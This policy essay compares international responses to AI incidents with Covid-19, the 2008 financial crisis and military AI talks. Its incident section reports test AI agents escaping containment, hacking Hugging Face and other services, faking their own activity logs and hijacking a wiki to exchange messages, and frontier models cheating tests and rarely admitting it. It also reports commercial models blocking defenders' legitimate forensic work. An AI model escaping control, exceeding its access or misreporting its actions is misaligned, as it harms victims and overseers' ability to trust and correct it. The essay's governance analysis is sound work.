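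The governments would need to agree beforehand on what counts as serious. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would rate a method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. No government has agreed to act on that scale. Allies would give up fairly little by adopting a common one, since each could still withdraw its own models immediately and would only have to explain the decision to the others in terms they had all accepted.

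## Incident response: the Hugging Face breach and the Grok images

The US government issued its June order to try to prevent an AI-assisted attack. In July, AI agents carried out an attack on their own, and the company testing them apparently did not realise it until the victim had published a blog post.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Responding to one looks like a poor task to delegate, because a state that waits for others may act too late. But a response has five steps, and they have very different deadlines:

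1. Detection: someone notices that something is wrong.
2. Notification: whoever knows tells the people affected, other possible targets and governments.
3. Containment: someone stops the harm from continuing or spreading.
4. Investigation: someone works out what happened and why.
5. Learning: companies and governments change their safeguards or rules.

### The breach and who stopped it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

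| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents operated inside Hugging Face's systems until the company stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published a notice, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 18 or 19 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had escaped |
| About 20 July | The two companies first spoke about the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted responsibility |
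| 28 July | OpenAI said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside reviewers published their reports |
| 25 September | OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about unexpected activity by its models |

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. They then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines.

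OpenAI's part in the detection is less clear. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But sources told Reuters, according to Security Affairs, that OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents only after reading Hugging Face's notice. The two accounts could both be true if the team found the evidence in its own records after reading the notice. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI made the discovery at least five days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion.

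### Which governments knew

Hugging Face had told law enforcement by the time it published its notice on 16 July, and Reuters' sources named the FBI. What OpenAI told the US government is less clear. On 23 July The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had reported the breach, but it declined to comment. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, according to a news report on the website of Democratic congressman Ted Lieu's office.

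European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before disclosing them publicly, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. This means OpenAI told them by 21 July. Anthropic had just disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests.

In the week of OpenAI's admission, the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed that a model it was testing had tried to hack the institute's test systems, though it did no damage. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* reports that the institute tightened its security but did not name the model's developer. The institute also said that every frontier model it had tested tried to cheat in some way, and that the models rarely admitted this when questioned. The disclosure was a useful warning to other testers but not a response to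 the breach, and neither company's account mentions the institute helping with containment.

### Why three state laws arguably required no report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

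The fourth category does not require harm, but it sets three conditions that an incident must meet together.

| Condition | Reason to think the breach met it | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may just have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had hidden their actions |
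| It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour | OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not attacks on real companies | The breach began during a test of hacking ability |
| The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe | The agents attacked a real company without human direction | The breach was a long way from causing mass casualties |

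Arnold and Llerena thought the third condition was the hardest to meet. California's officials also concluded that SB 53 did not apply. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. On 26 August the research organisation METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case that they deceived OpenAI.

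The sequence illustrates a flaw that Arnold and Llerena had identified in July. These laws require a developer to report only if it already knows that a model deceived it or has become more dangerous, but officials often need an investigation to find that out. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary. Covino and colleagues add that no federal law required a report either.

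### Whether Article 55 required one

The duty to report serious incidents under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act may also depend on whether harm has occurred. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), all four kinds of serious incident in the Act require that it has, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. In late July the law firm HSF Kramer thought that whether the duty applied would depend on consequences the companies were still investigating.

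The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI described the more capable of the two models involved as a research prototype that it never intended to release. But a Commission official told reporters that the rules, which do not apply during a test, do apply once a model has left the test environment and affected the EU market, as quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers disagree. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. By September, lawmakers were discussing whether to amend the law (MLex, 2026).

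The legal question mattered little in July because OpenAI told the Commission anyway. It mattered more in two cases that became public later. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages, making about 18,000 posts before outside researchers found the takeover. OpenAI filed an EU incident report, but the Commission would not say when (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The takeover did no measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline applied, if any. In the second case, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report (Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé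 un incident de sécurité*).

The Commission therefore learned more than California did, mostly because OpenAI chose to tell it. A company that expects a large fine may disclose less.

### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved, but it limited the scope of their 91-page report. Fortune (2026) says the reviewers were to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says the period began on 26 June. Both periods exclude May, when OpenAI had first detected irregular activity. The reviewers also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and repaired the failures. The report therefore told the public much less about the company's mistakes than about the agents' behaviour.

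Several authorities with the power to demand evidence started their own inquiries. Within days, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). According to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026), fifteen state attorneys general told the company on 4 August to preserve its records. California's attorney general also announced an investigation.

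In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details, including whether their models had affected organisations in the EU. By early December it was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). American states had written a joint letter, but there is no public sign that the Commission exchanged evidence with any American authority, although both sides were asking the same company about the same breach.

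The number of known victims kept growing. Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed on 28 July that the agents had hacked one of its customers (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)). By late September OpenAI had widened its review to its models' other activity on the internet and was notifying governments and universities, among others. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites newspaper reports that the US Commerce Department, which had ordered Anthropic to suspend its models in June, was among the organisations affected.

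The companies learned from the breach faster than governments changed their rules. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found its three incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, after opposing an earlier and stricter bill (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The White House showed companies its new framework for overseeing advanced models in early August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework contained no process for reporting incidents publicly, and officials did not let the companies photograph it.

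### The Grok images

The other incident happened in public. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Users of the social network X could upload someone's photograph and tell Grok to undress the person. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour, according to an estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite.

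Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how governments reacted. Most of them acted in January 2026.

| Authority | Action | Legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | Demanded a compliance report on 2 January | Rules for online platforms |
| European Commission | Ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok | Digital Services Act |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | National power to block online services |
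| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | National power to block online services |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January | Online Safety Act |
| California | The attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January | State law |
| France | Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February | An existing criminal inquiry, which prosecutors had widened |
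| Brazil | Prosecutors gave X five days to stop the images | Threat of legal action |

The two bans had the most immediate effect, but only inside Indonesia and Malaysia, which both lifted them within about a month. The investigations could lead to penalties later but did not stop any images by themselves. In mid-January X said it would block such images where they were illegal, but users elsewhere could still make them. Several governments had acted by then, so it's hard to tell whose pressure worked.

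The authorities in the table acted separately. The Commission is a partial exception because it acted for all 27 EU members, which had given it power over large online platforms years earlier. France still ran its own criminal inquiry because member states had kept control over most criminal law.

Just Security blames the poor result on missing infrastructure, not a lack of political will. That explanation is only partly convincing. Governments easily found out about the images, and the main ones responded within days. Exchanging information faster would not have made the images illegal anywhere. Governments lacked a common rule, so xAI could comply country by country.

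### What already exists across borders

The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on news reports. Its entry on the breach, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July and classes the event as an incident because it did real damage. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD tells readers not to treat it as its official view. The monitor helps researchers count and compare incidents, but it can't give early warning because it depends on press coverage.

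The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025, a standard set of questions for describing an AI incident. It makes reports from different countries easier to compare, but it does not oblige anyone to file one. Under the G7's reporting framework, which the OECD also runs, companies voluntarily answer questions about how they manage risk in general, but they do not have to send an alert when something goes wrong.

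Computer emergency teams are older and better suited to incidents. Governments, companies and universities began setting them up after a self-spreading program disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. Hundreds of teams now belong to an international forum, where they exchange technical warnings about flaws and attacks. No team can give another orders, and each decides for itself whether to publish a warning, block something or do nothing, so a government gives up very little by taking part.

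For example, Thailand's team passed on Hugging Face's warning by publishing a summary for Thai readers on 21 July, five days after the original notice (ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026)). Five days is slow for a warning, but nobody had to negotiate anything before the summary could be published.

Some governments have also set legal deadlines for victims to report attacks. Under the EU's main cybersecurity directive, organisations in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These deadlines are workable because the first message can be very short. But they apply to the organisation under attack, and in July the developer held much of the important evidence.

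### The proposal for a rapid response network

Just Security proposes a standing network of national AI safety institutes that would be bound to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses borders. Governments would also sign notification agreements modelled on nuclear hotlines. When one country's regulator identified a serious harm, the others would have a legal duty to respond as far as their own laws allowed. The proposal builds on OECD's *Safer together*, which argued that the institutes could agree on protocols for sharing data and communicating in emergencies.

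Such a network would first have to decide which incidents count. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for this and tried them on ten cases. Five warranted an international response, two warranted only an alert, and three warranted neither. Three kinds of event trigger a response before any harm is confirmed: a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, someone steals a model's parameters, or a developer loses control of a model. The loss-of-control trigger should cover the Hugging Face breach, which happened after they wrote the paper, although they assigned only an alert to another case of a misbehaving agent.

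Gomez and colleagues found that the Grok images also called for a response, but only when assessed together. They rated a single image as moderate harm, and both SB 53 and the AI Act treat incidents one at a time. Even the combined images did not reach "severe" in any category of harm on the detailed scale, because the scale has no good measure of distress or lost dignity. Officials using the same criteria could therefore disagree about an incident that most governments found intolerable.

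The network would not have helped contain the breach. If Hugging Face had told the American institute on 13 July, the day it ended the intrusion, partner institutes would have heard by 15 July, one day before the public did. Probably no one would have reported a cross-border harm that early, because Hugging Face is based in the United States and did not yet know who had attacked it.

The alert could still have helped with detection elsewhere. If each institute had asked its country's developers to check their records, OpenAI might have recognised its agents before 18 July, and Anthropic might have found its own incidents sooner. But an institute can pass on only what companies report to it, and the United States had not made such reports compulsory.

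The network would have suited the Grok case even less. At the peak rate, Grok would have made between 160,000 and 320,000 images before the deadline for exchanging data. More importantly, the institutes are mainly technical bodies that test models, while the power to act against X lay with regulators, prosecutors and courts. The proposed duty to respond is more relevant than the exchange of data, but a country without a suitable law could satisfy it by doing almost nothing. Just Security suggests a minimum response that every signatory could manage, but doesn't say what it would be.

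Membership is another difficulty, because the proposal includes India and China, and neither belongs to the institutes' existing network of ten members. A report on an escaped model would describe weaknesses in its developer's security, and the United States would hesitate to give China that information within 48 hours. The two governments have since agreed on a separate channel for AI incidents.

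Existing organisations could also do some of this work. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and that the UN's technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents. Neither step would need a new treaty. But the UN office, like the institutes, would be short of information, because it cannot demand records from companies.

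### Which steps states could delegate

| Step | What states could delegate | Speed needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Pooling reports to find patterns that no single victim can see | Days, while each victim watches its own systems constantly |
| Notification | Relaying a short warning to all members | Within 24 hours, with details to follow |
| Containment | Very little, unless a body already has enforcement powers | Minutes to hours in an attack, days for a harmful product |
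| Investigation | Rules for inquiries, a right to take part, and possibly the inquiry itself | Weeks to months |
| Learning | Shared definitions, test methods and recommendations | Months |

Containment depends on who controls the system. Hugging Face could remove the intruder because it ran the servers, and contacting an international body would only have taken up its engineers' time. xAI, the company that could stop the Grok images, was also producing them, so containment meant coercing xAI. An international body could do that only if states had already given it the power to enforce its decisions, as the EU's members have.

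Notification also needs speed, but it requires much less authority, because a body that relays warnings does not have to decide who was at fault or what anyone should do. States could let it pass on a two-line notice automatically and keep the right to withhold technical details. They would need domestic laws that require developers to report a loss of control even when nobody has been hurt, because otherwise the body would have no warnings to relay.

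Investigation is the most promising of the five, because once the intrusion was over, no emergency forced governments to work alone. OpenAI's reviewers took over a month, and the Commission was still assessing replies in December. Aviation offers a modest model. Under international rules, the country where an accident happened normally leads the inquiry, but the countries where the aircraft was built and registered can send their own experts. The rules also cover serious near misses, and inquiries are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. A similar rule for AI would have left the United States in charge of the Hugging Face inquiry while giving British or European experts, for example, access to evidence that OpenAI kept outside METR's review.

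The United States might still refuse if the evidence exposed a military capability or a secret about how its leading models work. States could start with a narrower agreement on preserving records, the one part of an investigation that cannot wait. The Commission ordered X to preserve records about two weeks after the Grok images began to spread, and the American attorneys general wrote to OpenAI three weeks after the breach. States could agree that any member's request to preserve evidence takes effect immediately in the developer's home country, and negotiate later over who can see it.

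## Urgent but not violent: Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis

A duty to report AI incidents across borders within a day or two would be new, but governments have accepted a similar duty for disease. Under the International Health Regulations, which Covid-19 tested in 2020, 196 states must quickly tell the UN's World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that might spread abroad.

Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis were both urgent, but neither gave governments much reason to fear an attack by another state, so they help separate the effect of urgency from that of potential violence. If urgency were enough to make states act alone, they should have done so in both crises. Most governments did act alone at their borders in 2020, but a few central banks coordinated within days in 2008.

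### What the health regulations require

A government that learns of an unusual outbreak must notify WHO if it judges that the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unexpected, it could spread abroad, or it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, in the amended text reproduced by the Council of the EU, gives governments 24 hours to notify WHO of a possible international health emergency. The 24 hours begin once officials have assessed the information, so a government can gain time by assessing slowly. WHO may also ask the government to verify unofficial reports, including news stories.

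WHO's Director-General can then declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General must consult the affected state and a committee of outside experts, but neither has a veto. States have thus let one international official make this decision, case by case and under time pressure.

The declaration has limited legal effect. It lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, such as screening passengers at airports, but states may ignore them. A state that goes further and seriously disrupts travel must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours, but WHO cannot fine or overrule it.

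### From Wuhan to the declaration

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority announces 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, and WHO's China office finds the notice online |
| 3 January 2020 | China gives WHO details of the outbreak |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
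| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22 and 23 January | WHO's expert committee meets and cannot agree, while China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declares an emergency |

The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency 30 days after the first public notice of the outbreak, when 18 countries outside China had reported 98 cases. A week earlier, several members of its emergency committee had thought it too soon, partly because the International Health Regulations gave them only a choice between a full emergency and nothing.

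A faster declaration might have saved some time, but many governments did little to prepare in the month after it came. Burci and Balcazar Moreno (2025), in *WHO’s reactions to COVID-19 between politics and managerialism*, judge that the regulations were inadequate to prevent the virus's rapid spread. WHO fell back on its standing as an expert because it had little else to rely on.

### Borders, masks and vaccines

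WHO did not recommend any travel or trade restrictions on 30 January, and by the end of February it was advising against them. The United States announced on 31 January that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. By 7 February WHO had identified 72 states with travel restrictions. Only 23 had officially reported them to WHO, which learned about the rest from public statements and the press. By late April the UN's tourism agency had found restrictions in all 217 destinations it tracked.

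WHO advised against travel bans partly because they burden travellers and partly because a country that expects others to close their borders has a reason to hide an outbreak. South Africa reported a new variant, later named Omicron, in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned travellers from southern Africa. South Africa complained that these governments were punishing it for good science.

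But some of the governments that ignored WHO acted reasonably. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders in March 2020 and kept deaths very low until most of their people were vaccinated. A government that waits for better evidence can't undo the infections that arrive in the meantime. Urgency therefore made it risky to defer to WHO, particularly because voters would blame their government rather than WHO at the next election.

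Governments also competed for supplies. In early March 2020, France requisitioned masks and Germany banned their export, even to other EU members. The European Commission got countries to lift such barriers within the EU, while the EU imposed its own controls on exports to the rest of the world. By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with pandemic-related export restrictions.

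The EU's members did better with vaccines. In June 2020 they agreed to let the Commission negotiate purchases for all of them, so they would not bid against one another. COVAX, the worldwide equivalent, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until mid-January 2022. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, held back exports for months in 2021 to vaccinate its own people.

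### What governments changed afterwards

WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The amendments added a higher level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency", and new provisions on financing and fair access to medical products. They did not make WHO's recommendations binding.

Amendments to WHO's global health rules bind every party that does not reject them in time, so states that object have to act. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). The amendments took effect that September for most other states. Barnett's *New Zealand rejects WHO pandemic reform*, a newsletter article hostile to the changes, counts twelve states that rejected them, including Italy and Argentina. The United States and Argentina have also left WHO altogether.

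The second reform is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted on 20 May 2025. It rules out any power for WHO to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. Under its main bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return participating manufacturers would set aside part of their vaccines, tests and medicines for WHO to distribute.

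States left the details of that bargain for a later annex, and they cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the genetic sequences. Developing countries object that they could not then trace who had used their data, and so could not claim a share of the resulting vaccines (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*).

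Negotiators missed their May 2026 target for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The UN General Assembly also adopted a political declaration on pandemics in October 2026, by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against. Cullinan (2026) reports in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* that the American delegate objected, among other things, to language that the delegate thought would commit states to agreements they had not joined. By the declaration's estimate, the world spends $15 billion a year too little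 on preparing for pandemics. A civil society alliance welcomed the declaration but complained that it contained few measurable commitments.

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda repeated part of the pattern of 2020. WHO declared an emergency in May 2026 and advised against closing borders, because people would switch to informal crossings that are harder to monitor (Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026)). It recommended screening travellers as they left the affected areas. The United States had imposed entry restrictions by 18 May, according to HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026). By 17 November WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

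### How a swap line works

In 2008 the emergency was a shortage of dollars. European banks had bought large amounts of American assets with short-term dollar loans that they had to keep renewing. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, lenders stopped trusting other banks and stopped lending to them. The European Central Bank (ECB) could create euros to help its banks, but only the US Federal Reserve could create dollars.

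A swap line is an agreement between two central banks to exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange. Suppose that a euro is worth $1.40 and euro-area banks need $14 billion:

1. The ECB gives the Federal Reserve €10 billion and receives $14 billion.
2. Both agree to reverse the exchange at the same rate on a fixed date, for example 84 days later. Neither loses if the euro rises or falls in the meantime.
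3. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area, which must pledge assets as security.
4. The banks repay the ECB. If one of them fails, the ECB bears any loss and still owes the Federal Reserve the full amount.
5. The ECB returns the $14 billion with interest, about $65 million at 2% a year, and gets its €10 billion back.

The Federal Reserve needs to trust only the other central bank. It does not have to judge whether a bank in Düsseldorf is sound, because the ECB, which knows more about that bank, takes the risk of lending to it.

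### Seven weeks in 2008

The Federal Reserve opened its first crisis swap lines, with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank, in December 2007. Three days after Lehman failed, it had lines with five central banks. In mid-October 2008 it removed the limits on four of these lines, and by the end of the month it had lines with fourteen central banks. The amount outstanding peaked at more than $580 billion in December 2008, over a quarter of the Federal Reserve's assets. Existing law let it lend on this scale without a vote in Congress.

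On 8 October 2008, the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland jointly announced interest rate cuts of half a percentage point each. The Bank of Japan, whose rate was already close to zero, only expressed support. China's central bank cut its rates the same day without joining the announcement. Each institution made its own decision, so none could bind another.

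The joint cut did not calm markets, and American shares fell by about 18% that week. The swap lines worked better. The premium banks abroad paid for dollars fell over the following months, but governments were also rescuing banks then, so the effect of the swap lines is hard to isolate.

During the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve chose which foreign central banks could borrow dollars from it through swap lines. Iceland, whose banking system collapsed that October, asked for a line and did not get one. On 29 October, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea received lines of up to $30 billion each. The same day, the International Monetary Fund, which states had set up to lend to countries in trouble, announced a new short-term loan for sound economies, but no country ever used it. Governments may have feared that borrowing from the Fund would make them look weak.

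### The slower work of reform

Central banks could supply dollars within days, but they could not quickly change the rules that had let banks take such risks. Leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, gave much of that work to two committees based in Basel, Switzerland.

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board at its London summit in April 2009 by giving an older forum more members and a broader mandate. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate new rules. It publishes a list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and its members review one another's progress. It works by consensus, and its charter creates no legal obligations.

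The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards for banks. In 2010 it agreed on Basel III, which raised the minimum for a bank's best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. Capital is the money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. Members phased in the first requirements until 2019. They agreed on the last major part in 2017, and the EU began to apply most of it in January 2025, more than sixteen years after Lehman Brothers failed.

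Some of this delay was deliberate, because a bank that has to raise capital overnight may stop lending, which would have deepened the recession. But the standards also have no legal force until each country writes them into its own law, and banks lobby at every stage. States accepted shared rules on condition that they controlled how and when to adopt them.

### When international bodies gain emergency powers

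WHO stayed within narrow limits during Covid-19, but it had gone well beyond them during the SARS outbreak, which spread from China in 2003. The regulations then in force barred WHO from publicising an outbreak without the affected state's approval. Its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, nevertheless warned travellers to avoid ten places, beginning with Hong Kong and Guangdong, and publicly rebuked China for withholding information. The outbreak ended within months, after 774 deaths.

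Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, calls this an "authority leap", in which an international body suddenly does something its rules do not allow and justifies it by necessity. He argues that such a leap requires at least the tacit consent of the most powerful members, because the body depends on them for money and recognition. The SARS warnings mostly harmed China and Canada, while the other powerful states got better protection without giving anything up.

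His account also covers the euro crisis that began in 2010. The ECB started to buy the bonds of indebted governments, although the EU treaties restrict its financing of governments. Most euro-area governments, including Germany's, privately supported the purchases. The ECB also joined the Commission and the International Monetary Fund in negotiating the spending cuts and reforms that countries such as Greece had to accept in return for loans.

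His third case does not fit well with the idea that states act alone when a problem is both urgent and violent. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. But the United States had largely drafted the resolution from its own law, so it gained worldwide rules and gave up almost nothing. Smaller countries had to change their laws, and some governments used the new laws against domestic opponents. A powerful state may see no need to choose between acting alone and using an international body if the body will do what the state wants.

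International bodies often keep the powers they take in an emergency. In 2005, WHO's members wrote many of the powers it had taken during SARS into the International Health Regulations, including the power to declare an emergency, which Tedros used in 2020. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that such powers last partly because the states that gain from them are usually strong enough to defend them. Rules that require near-unanimity also make any change hard to reverse, and a success such as SARS gives the body a precedent to cite.

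Yet some powers do shrink. WHO declared swine flu a pandemic in 2009, but the disease proved milder than many had feared, and a backlash led to new restrictions on WHO's authority. The Security Council also had to give terrorism suspects on its sanctions list more legal protection. Powerful states had backed both the list and the Council's orders to legislate, so power alone can't explain why only the orders survived intact. In *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations), Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the outcome depends on whether the body's defenders can persuade others that its measures were proportionate. That is harder once the danger looks exaggerated or the measures have harmed identifiable people.

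Kreuder-Sonnen selected crises in which international bodies had taken such powers, so, as he acknowledges, his cases tell us little about why they often do not. Covid-19 at least fits his condition about powerful states, because the United States did not even tacitly consent to more authority for WHO. President Trump suspended American funding for the organization in April 2020 and announced a withdrawal that July.

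### Why dollars crossed borders and masks did not

| | Swap lines | Travel advice | Masks and vaccines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who held the means to respond | The Federal Reserve | National governments | Manufacturers, and the governments that controlled their exports |
| How many had to agree | Two central banks for each line | Every government, separately | Dozens of governments and several companies |
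| Trust beforehand | Decades of regular contact | Routine reporting, but doubts about China's openness | Strongest inside the EU |
| Cost of helping others | Low | A possible outbreak at home | Fewer supplies at home |

The Federal Reserve could respond to the 2008 crisis because it could supply the dollars that banks needed. WHO controlled no borders and made no vaccines, so when it declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, it could only ask others to act. Brundtland's warning to travellers during the 2003 SARS outbreak succeeded because it relied on information, which WHO did have.

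The swap lines were also easier to agree on because each needed only two signatures. The Federal Reserve could start with the ECB and add others as the panic spread, and a refusal by one central bank would not have held up the rest. By contrast, negotiators of the pandemic agreement have to write a single text that satisfies both the countries that hold the pathogens and those that hold the factories.

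Trust between central bankers also helped. They had met in Basel about every two months for decades, and the Federal Reserve had run an earlier network of swap lines from 1962. They knew whom to call, as computer emergency teams do when they pass on warnings, and they had standard contracts to adapt. Iceland did not get a swap line, which suggests that personal contact was not enough for a country with little economic importance.

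The pandemic offers a better comparison, because both cases come from the same emergency. On 19 March 2020, days after the EU restricted exports of protective equipment, the Federal Reserve opened temporary swap lines with nine central banks, adding to its five permanent lines, one of which was with Canada. Yet in early April the US government asked the manufacturer 3M to stop sending respirators to Canada, and relented only after several days of protest. The two countries trusted each other as much as any pair of states, and only two governments had to agree. But the Federal Reserve could create more dollars and expected to get them back, while respirators took time to make and each one sent to Canada left one fewer for American nurses.

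The Federal Reserve was also protecting the United States. If European banks had run out of dollars, they would have dumped their American assets and cut off American borrowers. A government that shares a scarce vaccine gets some protection in return, but that protection comes later and is harder to explain to voters who are still waiting for a dose.

Most of this was cooperation without delegation, since the Federal Reserve answered to no international body. The ECB was the exception, because the 15 countries that used the euro in 2008 had handed it their monetary policy years earlier. Its Governing Council could decide by majority vote, and it joined the rate cut on 8 October without needing permission from those countries' finance ministers.

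## Military AI: the US-China incident channel and the UN weapons talks

Military AI, unlike a pandemic or a bank panic, gives governments reason to fear an attack by a rival. In one week of November 2026, the presidents of the United States and China talked in Shenzhen about keeping humans in control of AI, and diplomats in Geneva argued over whether to negotiate binding rules for weapons that choose their own targets.

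The US and Chinese presidents had agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, four months after their governments first discussed AI safeguards in Beijing. The UN weapons talks in Geneva had gone on for more than a decade without producing a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*. Under the agreement, either country could still use AI to detect missiles or to advise its leader on whether to launch, and neither gained a way to check that the other was complying.

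The subject came up during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were discussing safeguards for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he did not think the two countries would be talking about AI at all if China were ahead.

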